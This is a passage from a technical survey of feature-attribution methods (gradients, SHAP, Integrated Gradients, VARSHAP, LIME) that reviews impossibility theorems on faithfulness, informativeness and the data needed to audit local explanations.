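In the continuous function above, each ReLU has a bias of −1. When both features exceed 1, the input gradient is (3, 1), and the bias terms are 2 × (−1) = −2 and −2 × (−1) = 2. These four numbers are the same at (4, 4) and at (1.5, 1.5), so they satisfy weak dependence. They also give the right outputs, 12 + 4 − 2 + 2 = 16 at (4, 4) and 4.5 + 1.5 − 2 + 2 = 6 at (1.5, 1.5).

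The drawback is a longer explanation, with one score for each bias in the network as well as one for each feature. Each bias score also describes an internal unit, which has no obvious meaning. For image networks, Srinivas and Fleuret combine the scores into a single picture called FullGrad, and they note that the impossibility result applies to this picture too. When they blacked out the pixels that each method ranked lowest, FullGrad changed the output of an image classifier less than the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM did. Ignoring the signs of the scores when combining them worked well in that test but badly in another, where the task was to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3 by deleting pixels.

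### Getting the sign and the size right

A user may only want to know whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output. In *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022) call an attribution qualitatively faithful if its signs give this direction correctly. Raising a feature with a positive score must raise the output and lowering it must lower the output, with the reverse for negative scores. The local version requires this to hold within some distance, however small, for each explained input, and the global version requires it at every distance. Both versions change one feature at a time. They also ignore scores of zero, so an attribution that was always zero would pass. To rule this out, a strong version also requires that the output not respond to a feature with a zero score.

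The strong version of global faithfulness is impossible for some simple classifiers. Potyka and colleagues give the example of a classifier that flags unusually low or high values, with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x²)). Medical risks often have this shape, since both low and high blood pressure can be warning signs. At x = −0.5 the probability is 0.56. Raising x to 0 lowers it to 0.5, but raising x to 1 increases it to 0.73. Any single score for x, whether positive, negative or zero, would therefore be wrong for at least one of these changes. The slope at −0.5 is negative, and its sign correctly predicts the effect of any increase smaller than 1. At −0.05 this holds only for increases smaller than 0.1.

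For any differentiable classifier, the gradient is locally faithful in sign. If the classifier's output always moves in one direction as a feature increases, the gradient's sign for that feature is also correct globally. Potyka and colleagues also prove that no locally faithful attribution can give a feature the opposite sign to its gradient.

Quantitative faithfulness concerns the size of the scores. It requires the linear prediction from the scores s to have an error e(h) that shrinks faster than the step h:

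f(x + h) = f(x) + s·h + e(h), with e(h)/‖h‖ → 0 as h → 0

Only the gradient gives predictions whose error shrinks faster than the step away from the input. If two lists of scores both did, then moving feature i alone by a small amount h would make their predictions differ by h times the difference between their scores for that feature. Since both errors shrink faster than h, the two scores must be equal. For the product, the equal split has an error of t(1 − t) at (1 − t, 1 − t), which is nearly proportional to the step when t is small, while the gradient's error is t².

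Potyka and colleagues conclude that any other attribution rests on an inferior approximation of the classifier. This is true for sufficiently small steps in any direction where the two attributions predict different changes, but not for larger steps, because the equal split is more accurate once t exceeds one half. For most non-linear models, even monotonic ones, an attribution cannot correctly predict the size of changes across the whole input space, because the model's slope varies.

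Potyka and colleagues compared the gradient with LIME, SHAP and SILO, a method that fits a linear model to training examples chosen by a random forest. They used three medical and banknote data sets with 5 to 30 features. For logistic regression, they measured how well each method's ranking of the features matched the ranking by weight, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The gradient scored 1 by construction. For neural networks with five hidden layers, where no true ranking was available, they compared the other methods with the gradient.

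| Data set | Model | LIME | SILO | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Logistic regression | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Banknotes | Logistic regression | 1.00 | 0.98 | −0.07 |
| Breast cancer | Logistic regression | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Diabetes | Neural network | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| Banknotes | Neural network | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Breast cancer | Neural network | 0.94 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

They conclude that SHAP does not seem to capture the classifier's true behaviour at all. The low figures do not establish this, because they come from comparing SHAP scores, which are contributions, with sensitivities. In a linear model, even a heavily weighted feature correctly gets a SHAP score near zero when its value is close to the average. The first patient in the diabetes test data may be an example. Body mass index has the second-largest weight in the model, 2.855, but SHAP gives it a score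 of −0.006, as one would expect for a patient whose body mass index is just below average.

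## Proofs about inference: what an attribution reveals about a model's behaviour

The proofs in the previous section start from a known model and measure how far a linear description departs from it. Most people who receive an attribution, such as loan applicants or outside auditors, must instead infer from the scores what the model would do if a feature changed. That inference is sound only if every model that could have produced the scores would respond to the change the same way.

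### Inference as a statistical test

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, treat this inference as a statistical test. The user chooses one feature and a radius δ, and forms two hypotheses about how the output changes as the feature moves within δ of its value while the others stay fixed. One hypothesis might be that the output rises with the feature, and the other that it falls. A test is any rule that takes the attribution and returns a probability of rejecting the first hypothesis in favour of the second. Two numbers measure its quality:

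- The specificity is the lowest probability, among all models that fit the first hypothesis, that the user correctly keeps it.
- The detection rate is the lowest probability, among all models that fit the second hypothesis, that the user correctly rejects the first.

A user who ignores the attribution and rejects the first hypothesis at random with probability τ has a specificity of 1 − τ and a detection rate of τ. These sum to 1, so a useful test must have a sum above 1. By the theorem, no test based on the scores of a complete and linear attribution method does.

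"Linear" here describes the method, not the model. If the model is a sum of separate curves, one for each feature, a linear method gives each feature the score it would get if its curve were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP are complete and linear. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME are not complete, so the theorem does not cover them.

The theorem has two conditions. First, the feature must vary continuously around its value, and part of the baseline must lie more than δ away from that value. For SHAP, which uses the training data as its baseline, one training example outside the interval is enough. Second, the class of possible models must include functions that follow either hypothesis inside the interval and continue as straight lines outside it. Sufficiently large ReLU networks meet this condition because they can compute any continuous function made of finitely many linear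 pieces.

### Models that share a score

A model with one feature shows how the proof works. Let the explained input be x = 2, the baseline 0 and the radius 0.5, and consider three small ReLU models:

A(x) = 1 − x/3 + (4/3)·ReLU(x − 1.5)

B(x) = 1 + x/3 − (4/3)·ReLU(x − 1.5)

C(x) = 3 − 5x/3 + (8/3)·ReLU(x − 1.5)

With a single feature, completeness determines the score, which must equal the output at 2 minus the output at 0.

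| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Slope from 1.5 to 2.5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 1 | +1 | −2 |

Models A and B have the same score but respond to the feature in opposite directions. Models A and C behave identically when the feature is between 1.5 and 2.5 but have different scores. A feature with a score of zero can still affect the output, as in model A, and raising a feature with a negative score does not necessarily lower the output, as model C shows.

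The general proof follows the same steps:

1. Choose any behaviour inside the interval. Build a model that depends on the chosen feature alone, has this behaviour inside the interval, and continues as a straight line outside it.
2. By linearity and completeness, every other feature scores zero, and the chosen feature's score is the output at the explained input minus the average output over the baseline.
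3. Tilting the line outside the interval changes that average, so the score can take any value.
4. Build one such model for each hypothesis, with the same score. The test must reject the first hypothesis with the same probability p for both models, so its specificity is at most 1 − p and its detection rate is at most p.

The models do not have to be steep. The slopes of A and B never exceed 1 in absolute value, and Bilodeau and colleagues note that the theorem still holds when steepness is limited.

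In practice the user also sees the prediction, which the theorem leaves out. The prediction does not help to separate A from B, since both return 1. It would help in one of the paper's applications, the search for spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray that should not affect a diagnosis. There the paper compares a model that always returns 0 with one that always returns ε. Neither responds to the feature, and a user can tell them apart from their predictions alone. The conclusion still holds if the second model instead returns 0 at the explained input and its output rises to ε within the interval.

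Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival. The theorem does not cover this case, because it requires a feature with more than a few possible values, and a criterion is either applied or dropped. The inference is still unsafe, because positive and negative contributions can cancel. Suppose an outcome improves by 1 only when exactly one of two criteria applies. With both applied, each criterion has a Shapley value of zero, because it adds 1 if it is applied first and subtracts 1 if it is applied second. Yet dropping either one improves the outcome by 1.

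### Why a smaller neighbourhood does not help

The scores remain unreliable for very small changes, because the theorem holds for every positive δ, and a smaller δ makes the condition on the baseline easier to meet. Even if model A were required to rise only between 1.99 and 2.01, its output at 0, and therefore its score, could still take any value. Here the inference fails within the interval the user asked about, whereas the no free lunch theorem of the previous section guarantees a large error somewhere in the input space, possibly far from the explained input.

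Moving the baseline closer to the input helps if the slope changes at a limited rate. For a model with one feature, the score divided by the distance D from the baseline is the average slope over that distance. By the error bound in the previous section, this average differs from the slope at the input by at most βD/2, where β limits how fast the slope changes. The functions 1 + x(2 − x)/2 and 1 − x(2 − x)/2 reach this bound. Both have β = 1 and a score of zero at x = 2 with a baseline of 0, but their slopes at x = 2 are −1 and +1. With a baseline 0.2 away, the average slope would be within 0.1 of the slope at the input.

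Bilodeau and colleagues call a feature insensitive if moving it by up to δ changes the output by at most δε/2, and sensitive if doing so changes the output by more than δε. They prove that the gradient, unlike complete and linear methods, can always separate the two if δ is small enough. However, they choose δ after fixing the model, and a δ that works for one model may not work for another. For any given δ, the function 4ε·ReLU(t − δ/2), where t is the distance moved, rises by 2δε as t increases from 0 to δ, but its gradient at the explained input is zero, the same as a constant function's. A user who does not know the model therefore cannot know whether δ is small enough. If the user knows that the gradient changes at a rate of at most β, then δ = ε/(2β) works for every model that meets this bound.

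### Average models and trained networks

Specificity and detection rate are worst cases over a class of models, and training might rarely produce the worst models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also study an average case. They use models of the form a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They compare the sign of the score at x = 1 with the sign of the slope, and conclude that the signs disagree for 25% to 50% of the models.

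For example, with n = 2 and a baseline spread evenly from −1.5 to 1.5, the score is 0.25a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. The signs disagree when a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens 31% of the time. The paper's calculation assumes that the baseline averages zero, although the proposition does not state this. A fixed baseline of 0.9 meets the stated conditions, but it is close to the input, and the signs disagree for fewer than 1% of the models.

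Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on five tabular data sets (wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and abalone) and three image data sets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each data set, they trained ten networks from different random starts and explained each network's output on 20 test inputs. They found the network's true behaviour by using 20 altered copies of the input, moving one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction.

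One task was to decide whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering the feature would, based on whether its attribution score exceeded a threshold. The other was to find features that affected the output more than 80% of features do, based on the size of their scores. Varying the threshold gave a curve of correct detections against false alarms, and each curve was compared with the straight line that random guessing produces.

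SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost all experiments. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but no method did clearly better than chance on images. The results were similar for neighbourhoods from 1% to 50% of the feature's range.

Non-linearity accounts for only part of the poor results on the first task. On a linear model, SHAP scores each feature as its weight multiplied by its signed difference from the average, so the score has the wrong sign for this task whenever the feature is below average. Integrated Gradients with an average baseline does the same. The test would therefore be close to random guessing even on a linear model. A baseline of minimum values avoids the problem, because no feature can be below its minimum. Bilodeau and colleagues found that this baseline generally worked better than the average.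 The theorem does not have this weakness, because it still applies if the user divides the score by the difference from the baseline or processes it in any other way.

The image results need a different explanation, because the gradient also failed on images and it has no baseline. The task required SHAP to judge single pixels, but the software approximated the scores by hiding groups of pixels.

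### Querying the model instead

A user who can run the model has a direct alternative. To find out whether a feature matters within an interval, one can try random values of it and look at the outputs. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a case in which the output is either zero throughout an interval of length δ or reaches at least ε somewhere in it, and in which the model's slope never exceeds L. The user tries n random values and concludes that the feature matters if any output is above zero. This rule never raises a false alarm, and they give its detection rate as

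1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

The formula follows from the limit L on the slope. If the output reaches ε at some point, it must stay above zero within ε/L on either side, so each random value lands there with probability 2ε/(Lδ). With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that probability is 40%, and five queries detect the effect 92% of the time.

This estimate is too optimistic when the peak lies at the edge of the interval, because half of the region around it then falls outside. Each query then has only a 20% chance of detecting the peak, and a 90% detection rate takes 11 queries. The difference is larger when several features change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 queries would give a detection rate of over 90%, but a peak in the corner of the region would require about 22 million. They also prove that, for any strategy that does not exploit the model's structure,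 the worst-case number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features.

### Which functions remain possible

Günther and colleagues ask whether an explanation narrows down the model's behaviour at all, which is a broader question than whether an attribution separates two chosen hypotheses. The user begins with a class of functions that the model could be, such as all decision trees of a certain depth. After learning the prediction, the user keeps only the functions that return the same output at the explained input (the predict set). After learning the explanation, the user keeps only those that also have the same explanation (the explain set).

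The explain set is nearly always smaller, but this may reveal little about the model's behaviour. A decision tree, for example, returns a constant value within each of its boxes, so its gradient is zero except at the splits, where it is undefined. Learning that the gradient is zero excludes only the trees that have a split exactly at the explained input. Moving such a split slightly enough gives a tree that the explanation allows and that returns the same outputs on any given finite sample of other inputs.

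A 2026 revision of the paper therefore defines an informative explanation by its consequences for other inputs. For a random sample of n inputs from the data distribution, an explanation is informative if there is a positive probability that some function in the predict set gives outputs on the sample that no function in the explain set can match. If the explanation is uninformative, then on practically every sample the model could still give any combination of outputs that was possible before the user saw it.

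For linear functions, the gradient is as informative as possible, because the prediction and the gradient together determine the function. Günther and colleagues compare linear functions with differentiable functions that stay within a small distance ε of some linear function. For instance, the function x + 0.001·sin(2000x) is never more than 0.001 from the line x, but its slope varies between −1 and 3.

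On this wider class the gradient is uninformative. For any function g in the predict set and any random sample, with probability 1 no sampled input coincides with the explained input, so some small ball around the explained input contains none of the sample. Replacing g with the true model f inside the ball, and joining the two smoothly, gives a new function. It has the same prediction and gradient as f at the explained input, matches g on the whole sample, and still stays within ε of a linear function if the ball is small enough.

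The problem is measuring the slope at a single point. Comparing the outputs of x + 0.001·sin(2000x) at two inputs 0.2 apart gives a slope within 0.01 of 1. A method that fits a line over a wide enough neighbourhood can therefore recover the overall trend where the gradient cannot.

### Limits on the gradient

Theorem 5.2 in the 2026 version identifies which assumptions make the gradient informative. A limit α on the size of the gradient is not enough. Suppose a function g has the right prediction but the wrong gradient at the explained input x₀. One can correct the gradient by adding a ripple,

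(1/k)·sin( k·(∇f(x₀) − ∇g(x₀))·(x − x₀) )·φ(x)

where φ is a smooth bump that equals 1 at x₀ and zero at every sampled input. The ripple is zero at x₀, so the prediction stays the same, and its gradient there is exactly the missing difference ∇f(x₀) − ∇g(x₀). With a narrow enough bump and a large enough k, the gradient of the sum stays below α everywhere. The sum therefore belongs to the class, has the gradient of f at x₀ and matches g on the whole sample.

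A ripple of this kind changes the gradient over a very short distance. If the gradient can also change at a rate of at most β, the construction fails and the gradient becomes informative. Suppose a model of one feature has an output of 1 and a slope of 2 at the explained input, with α = 5 and β = 4. Before learning the slope, the user knows only that increasing the input by 0.1 would give an output between 0.5 and 1.5. Learning the slope narrows that range to between 1.18 and 1.22.

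The theorem also covers polynomials. If their degree is unlimited, the gradient is uninformative, because for any sample and any chosen gradient at x₀, some polynomial passes through the sample and has that gradient. The gradient is informative if both the degree and the coefficients have known limits.

### SHAP and the depth of trees

Although SHAP scores depend on the model's behaviour across the whole data distribution, they are not always informative. Theorem 6.2 shows that for decision trees, SHAP is informative for large enough samples if the trees' depth has a known limit, but uninformative if they can be of any depth.

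Günther and colleagues use the common version of SHAP, which replaces absent features without regard to the others. For a tree with two features, the SHAP scores at the input (0.3, 0.7) depend on four quantities: the output at that input, the average output along the line x₁ = 0.3, the average along the line x₂ = 0.7, and the average over all the data. When the features vary continuously, a random sample has no inputs on either line. One can therefore set the output to any value in a small box around each sampled input, away from both lines. Changing the output in one more rectangle, away from the lines and the boxes, then restores the overall average. The new tree is deeper but has the same SHAP scores at (0.3, 0.7).

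The same holds for a model that adds up a separate function of each feature, if each function is a tree of unlimited depth. SHAP measures each feature's contribution to such a model exactly, but a function's value at one point does not limit its value elsewhere.

A tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ boxes. If a sample needs all of them, there is no spare box whose output can be set to restore the average output. By completeness, the SHAP scores sum to the prediction minus this average, so they reveal the average and rule out some combinations of outputs. The proof uses only this average from the scores. It therefore shows that SHAP reveals a fact about the whole data distribution, which may give little information about the neighbourhood of the explained input.

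The samples also have to be large. For functions that are constant on each cell of a known grid, the proof that SHAP is informative requires at least one sampled input in every cell but one. With ten features and ten divisions of each, that is about ten billion inputs. Even with a known grid, SHAP can be uninformative if it evaluates the model on combinations of features that never occur. If two features are always equal in the data, changing the model's outputs where they differ can produce any SHAP scores the model's class allows without affecting any real prediction. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is then uninformative for grid functions whose average output the user already knows.

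| What the user knows about the model | Explanation | Informative? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, with limited weights | Gradient | Yes |
| Differentiable and close to linear | Gradient | No |
| Limited gradient | Gradient | No |
| Limited gradient that changes at a limited rate | Gradient | Yes |
| Piecewise linear, with known regions | Gradient | Yes |
| Decision tree of any depth | SHAP | No |
| Decision tree of limited depth | SHAP | Yes, for large enough samples |

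### How the paper changed

The 2025 version had the title *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* and a stricter definition. It used Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a set can fit random labels:

R(F) = E[ max over f in F of (1/n)·Σ σᵢ·f(xᵢ) ]

Here the xᵢ are sampled inputs, and each label σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. An explanation is informative if the explain set has lower complexity than the predict set.

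An explanation that meets the old definition also meets the new one, but some explanations meet only the new one. For example, if trees of limited depth can return outputs of any size, both sets have infinite complexity, so SHAP fails the old definition even though it rules out some behaviour. Calling an explanation "informative" is therefore a weaker claim under the new definition, and calling it "uninformative" is a stronger one.

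The new version also corrects an error about deep trees. The 2025 proposition stated that SHAP was uninformative for every deep tree with outputs between −1 and 1. But if a tree always returns 1, its SHAP scores imply that its average output is 1, and any function within those limits that has this average must also return 1, except on inputs that have zero probability. The 2026 theorem avoids this error by dropping the limits on the output.

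The new title, *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, suits the results better than the old one. A straight line with tiny ripples is simple by most standards, but its gradient is uninformative unless the user knows how sharp the ripples can be.

### Possible models and probable models

The results in both papers cover every model the user cannot rule out, whether or not training is likely to produce it. Suppose an auditor believes that 99% of the networks a bank might plausibly use have gradients that change slowly. The gradient then gives the auditor a good estimate of the output for nearby inputs, with a small chance of serious error. It may still be uninformative under Günther and colleagues' definition, because the remaining 1% of networks could behave in any way. Similarly, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a complete and linear attribution cannot guarantee better inference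 than guessing, but such an attribution may still be useful for a typical trained network. Their evidence on this comes only from experiments with small networks.

"Informative" is also a weak standard, since an explanation meets it by ruling out a single combination of outputs that has some chance of mattering. With a slope of 2, the gradient guarantees that the output rises for steps shorter than 1 if β = 4, but only for steps shorter than 0.001 if β = 4,000. The explanation is informative in both cases, but in the second there may be no real input close enough for the guarantee to apply. The definition also gives no method for extracting the information.

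In the 2025 version, Günther and colleagues conclude that current local explanations are "meaningless" unless the developer vouches that the model is simple or the explanation stable. They doubt that such explanations could satisfy Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions. Their concern is reasonable for someone who receives only a prediction and a list of scores, but it applies less to a regulator who can query the model or a developer who can inspect its weights.

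### Whether ReLU networks meet the conditions

ReLU networks easily satisfy the conditions of Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, as models A, B and C show. Günther and colleagues prove that the gradient is informative for smooth functions under a condition that ReLU networks do not meet, because their gradients jump at the boundaries between linear regions.

An appendix to the 2026 version covers piecewise linear functions whose regions are known in advance. The gradient is informative for these functions because it determines every output in the region containing the explained input. In a neural network, however, the region boundaries depend on the trained weights, so someone who knows only that the model is a ReLU network does not know where they are. A large enough network could have a tiny region around the explained input with a gradient unrelated to the model's behaviour elsewhere.

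A known limit on the network's size would help, as a limit on depth does for trees. With one feature, if fitting the sample requires every bend the network can make, none are left to change the slope at the explained input. But a network with millions of units can bend so many times that the sample would have to be enormous.

A more practical option is for the developer to supply more information. Günther and colleagues propose a locally stable explanation, which consists of the usual explanation, a radius r, and a limit δ on how fast the explanation changes within that radius. They prove that gradient explanations of this kind are informative for any continuously differentiable function with a limited gradient, even though the gradient alone is not.

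The theorem does not formally cover ReLU networks, but the idea applies to them too. For the six-unit network in the first section, the developer could report the gradient (−1, 0) at the input (1, 1.1), with r = 0.07 and δ = 0. Anyone who trusts this report knows exactly how the model behaves within 0.07 of the input. But the report must be true, and establishing r and δ requires access to the model or a great many queries.

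### Attribution within a neighbourhood

Another response is to remove the distant baseline. *VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) does this by adding random noise to the explained input. It keeps the Shapley formula but replaces the expected output for a set of known features with the variance of the output when those features stay fixed at their true values and the others vary. The noisy inputs follow a normal distribution centred on the original input, and the noise variance for each feature is a chosen multiple α of that feature's variance in the training data. Fixing an influential feature reduces the output variance, so its score is usually negative, and a more negative score means that the feature matters more. For a linear model with weights wⱼ, the score of feature j is −wⱼ² times the variance of its noise.

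If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 at x = 2, models A and C, which are identical near that input, now both score −0.01 instead of 0 and −2. A model that is flat between 1.5 and 2.5 scores close to zero, unless its slope outside that interval is in the thousands. VARSHAP can therefore detect whether a feature matters locally. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues shows that SHAP cannot guarantee this.

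But model B, whose output falls where A's rises, also scores −0.01. Gajewski and colleagues require their measure to treat increases and decreases alike, and they show that only variance meets this and their other requirements. A loan applicant therefore cannot use the scores to decide whether to raise or lower a feature, and VARSHAP does no better than random guessing on that task.

VARSHAP also lacks the usual form of completeness. Its scores sum to the negative of the total local variance, not to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, so they do not show how much each feature contributed to the prediction. In the earlier example of a function that rises to 1 and then stays level, VARSHAP, like the gradient, gives the feature a score close to zero on the level part, even though the feature accounts for the whole output.

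Gajewski and colleagues simulated three groups of patients with two features, x₁ and x₂. In one version of the data, every patient's outcome was x₁ + 0.2·x₂. In the other, they changed the outcome for one group to x₁ − 0.05·x₁·x₂. They then explained the prediction for a patient at the centre of a group whose formula had not changed. The SHAP score for x₂ changed from positive to negative between the two versions, while the VARSHAP and LIME scores stayed nearly the same. This also happened when they used the exact formulas instead of trained networks, so training errors cannot explain it.

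In another test, the outcome was |x₁ + x₂|, and a third feature had no effect. Near the crease at x₁ + x₂ = 0, SHAP and VARSHAP assigned almost no importance to the third feature, but LIME assigned it a substantial share. Gajewski and colleagues attribute this to LIME's assumption of local linearity. That assumption can be only part of the reason, because an exact linear fit with independent noise gives an irrelevant feature a coefficient of zero. The other two coefficients are also small near the crease, so random error from using a limited number of altered copies of the input may have looked large by comparison.

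One comparison ranked eight versions of VARSHAP, SHAP and LIME on handwritten digits, wine quality and Parkinson's disease data, using 12 measures. VARSHAP had the best average rank, at 3.39, compared with 3.74 for SHAP with sampled data and 5.51 for the best version of LIME. Its advantage came from measures of stability and simplicity. SHAP with sampled data ranked first on three of the six measures of faithfulness, which test whether high-scoring features affect the output, and LIME ranked first on the other three.

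The user also has to choose the width of the noise. Gajewski and colleagues tried widths of 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0, and the two larger ones tied for the best average rank. At 1.0, the noise varies as much as the training data, so the explanation is barely local.

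## Measures of how accurate an explanation is and how far it holds

VARSHAP lets the user set how far from the explained input an explanation should hold. This setting does not show whether the explanation is accurate within that distance, or whether any real inputs lie within it. Measuring both requires a definition of an explanation that includes its neighbourhood.

### An explanation as a region and a simple model

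Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, define an explanation of a classifier f at an input x as a pair. One part is a region R that contains x, and the other is a simple classifier g that should agree with f inside R. The local loss is how often the two classifiers disagree on inputs from the region:

L(x) = P( g(z) ≠ f(z), given that z is in R )

where z is a random input from the data distribution. Suppose a bank tells an approved applicant that its model approves people who earn over 40,000 dollars and have missed no payments. If the model rejects 3% of the applicants who fit that description, the local loss is 0.03.

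Several explainers fit this form. Anchors returns a box around the input in which the prediction rarely changes, so g is a constant. A gradient gives a linear classifier that should hold in a small ball around the input, and one can read LIME similarly. But gradient methods and LIME do not normally state the size of the region, so someone has to choose a radius before computing the local loss.

The framework leaves out SHAP because it is unclear which region a list of Shapley values describes and which classifier it implies. Han and colleagues treat KernelSHAP as a linear fit, but this does not help with continuous data, because the altered copies KernelSHAP uses are a finite set of points and a random input has zero probability of matching any of them. The definitions also cover only binary classifiers, although Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg note that a mean squared difference could replace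 the rate of disagreement when outputs are numbers.

*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) uses a similar definition for both local and global explanations. The region is a ball around the input for a local explanation and, for a global one, everywhere people will use the original model.

### Why an average hides failures

An explainer that is slightly wrong everywhere can have the same average local loss as one that fails completely on a few inputs. Suppose explainer A has a local loss of 0.1 at every input, while explainer B has a local loss of 1 on a tenth of inputs and zero on the rest. Both average 0.1, but B would give one applicant in ten an explanation that is wrong about every similar applicant.

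Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore ask the user to choose a threshold γ for the local loss. The explainability loss is the share of inputs that reach or exceed it:

L_γ = P( L(x) ≥ γ )

At a threshold of 0.2, the explainability loss is 0 for A and 0.1 for B. At a threshold of 0.05, it is 1 for A and still 0.1 for B, so the ranking reverses. An explainability loss means little without its threshold, and reporting it at several thresholds is more useful because this shows how the losses are spread.

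### Accuracy against coverage

If a region contains only the explained input, any g that returns the model's prediction there has a local loss of zero, but it adds no information beyond that prediction. A region that contains all the data would require g to match the whole model, which a simple classifier can rarely do. Rao proves that, on average, the best local explanations have no more error than the best global explanation of the same complexity.

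Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg measure an explanation's coverage by its local mass, the probability that a random input falls in its region R. An explainer's locality, λ, is its smallest local mass over all inputs. They treat both as properties to report rather than scores to maximise, because no region size is ideal for every purpose.

Local mass can fall very quickly as the number of features grows. Suppose the data are uniform on a unit cube, and the region is a box inside the cube that extends 0.1 in each direction from the explained input. The box then spans a fifth of each feature's range. With two features it holds 0.2² = 4% of the data, and with ten, 0.2¹⁰, or about one ten-millionth. To hold 4% of the data with ten features, the box would have to span 72% of each feature's range, which few people would call local. Real data seldom fill a cube evenly. If they lie close to a lower-dimensional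 surface, local mass depends mainly on that surface's dimension and falls more slowly.

### How much data an audit needs

Suppose a company explains its decisions to job applicants, and the applicants pool their results to check whether the explanations are true. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg model this as an audit with limited access. The auditor receives a random sample of n inputs, with the model's decision and an explanation (R, g) for each, but cannot run the model on inputs they choose. The auditor tries to estimate the explainability loss.

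The audit succeeds if the estimate is between

L_γ(1+ε₁) − ε₂ and L_γ(1−ε₁) + ε₂

so ε₁ is a tolerance for the threshold and ε₂ a tolerance for the share of inputs. With γ = 0.2 and ε₁ = 0.1, for example, the auditor does not have to separate local losses of 0.19 from local losses of 0.21.

To check an explanation, the auditor needs enough sampled inputs in its region. With only one input per region, the auditor sees disagreement at about 10% of inputs under either explainer A or explainer B, and so cannot tell an explainability loss of 0 from one of 0.1. Two inputs per region would help, because the auditor would see disagreement at both inputs in 1% of regions under A and in 10% under B.

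The proof of the lower bound extends this idea to larger numbers of inputs per region. It divides the input space into boxes and builds two families of models that differ in how disagreements are spread among the boxes. The average rate of disagreement is the same in both families, as are the averages of its square, its cube and so on up to a high power. With both tolerances at 0.01, as many as 23 inputs in a box give no information about which family the model belongs to, even though the two families have different explainability losses.

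The theorem states that for every auditor and nearly every continuous data distribution, there are a model and an explainer with locality λ for which the audit fails at least a third of the time if

n ≤ c₀ / ( ε·λ^(1 − c₁ε) )

where ε is the larger of the two tolerances. The proof gives c₀ = 1/2592 and c₁ = 8. With tolerances of 0.01 and a locality of one ten-millionth, a sample of about 100,000 is therefore too small.

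Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also give a procedure that always works with enough data. It sets aside some explanations to audit and uses the remaining inputs to check them. Apart from logarithmic factors, it needs at most

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

inputs. Suppose γ = 0.2, ε₁ = 0.1 and ε₂ = 0.05, and the auditor wants to be 95% confident. The procedure then audits about 134,000 explanations and needs about 14,000 other inputs in the region of each. A sample of 350,000 would supply that many on average for the box with two features. For the box with ten features, it would take about 140 billion.

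The two bounds are far apart. With tolerances of 0.01, the procedure would need about 16 trillion inputs for the box with ten features, while the lower bound is 100,000. The lower bound also applies to the hardest case, in which the explainer always predicts +1, even for inputs where the model has just returned −1. Applicants would immediately be suspicious of such explanations. The theorem therefore does not establish how much data an audit needs when every explanation agrees with the decision it explains.

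Locality can also understate how large the regions typically are, because a single tiny region makes it small even if all the others are large. *Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by counting separate neighbourhoods. The paper studies how to estimate the average label in the neighbourhood of every input from a labelled sample. Estimating these averages is the same as auditing explanations with a constant g. If labels are 0 or 1 and g always returns 1, the local loss is one minus the average label.

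If nothing is known about the model, the required sample size is roughly proportional to the size of the largest set of inputs in which no input lies in another's neighbourhood. For boxes that extend 0.1 in each direction on a unit cube, at most ten such inputs fit along each axis, so the largest set has 100 members with two features and 10 billion with ten. The guarantee limits the average squared error of the estimates. If that average is 0.0001, at most 1% of the estimated local losses can be off by 0.1 or more.

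An auditor who can run the model can test altered copies of the explained input, as Koriche and colleagues do, instead of waiting for inputs to fall in a region. For the version of their method that finds the best-fitting explanation exactly, the number of copies needed depends on the number of scored features, the logarithm of the total number of features and the desired accuracy, but not on how tightly the copies cluster around the input. However, the copies need not resemble real data, so the resulting error may describe inputs that never occur. To measure the local loss, an auditor would still need to know how real data are distributed inside the region.

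Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can never guarantee that explanations of high-dimensional models are true, and that only an auditor with more access can. Even passing an audit would not be enough to establish trust, because a provider could choose explanations that match the model closely but still mislead people.

### Accurate linear explanations can be tiny

Whether an audit is feasible depends on how small the regions have to be. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example in which every accurate linear explanation covers very little of the data. The data is split equally among three concentric spheres in d dimensions. The middle sphere has radius 1, and the other two are slightly smaller and slightly larger. The model returns −1 on the middle sphere and +1 on the other two. Each explanation consists of a ball and a linear classifier, which separates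 the two classes with a flat boundary.

For explained inputs on the outer sphere in d ≥ 5 dimensions, the theorem shows that either the local loss is at least 1/6 or the local mass is at most 3^(1−d). This upper limit on the mass is about one input in 20,000 in ten dimensions and about one in 10⁴⁷ in 100 dimensions.

1. A ball that holds more data than this must cover a large cap of at least one sphere. Because the spheres are so close together, it covers nearly the same cap on the middle sphere and on one of its neighbours.
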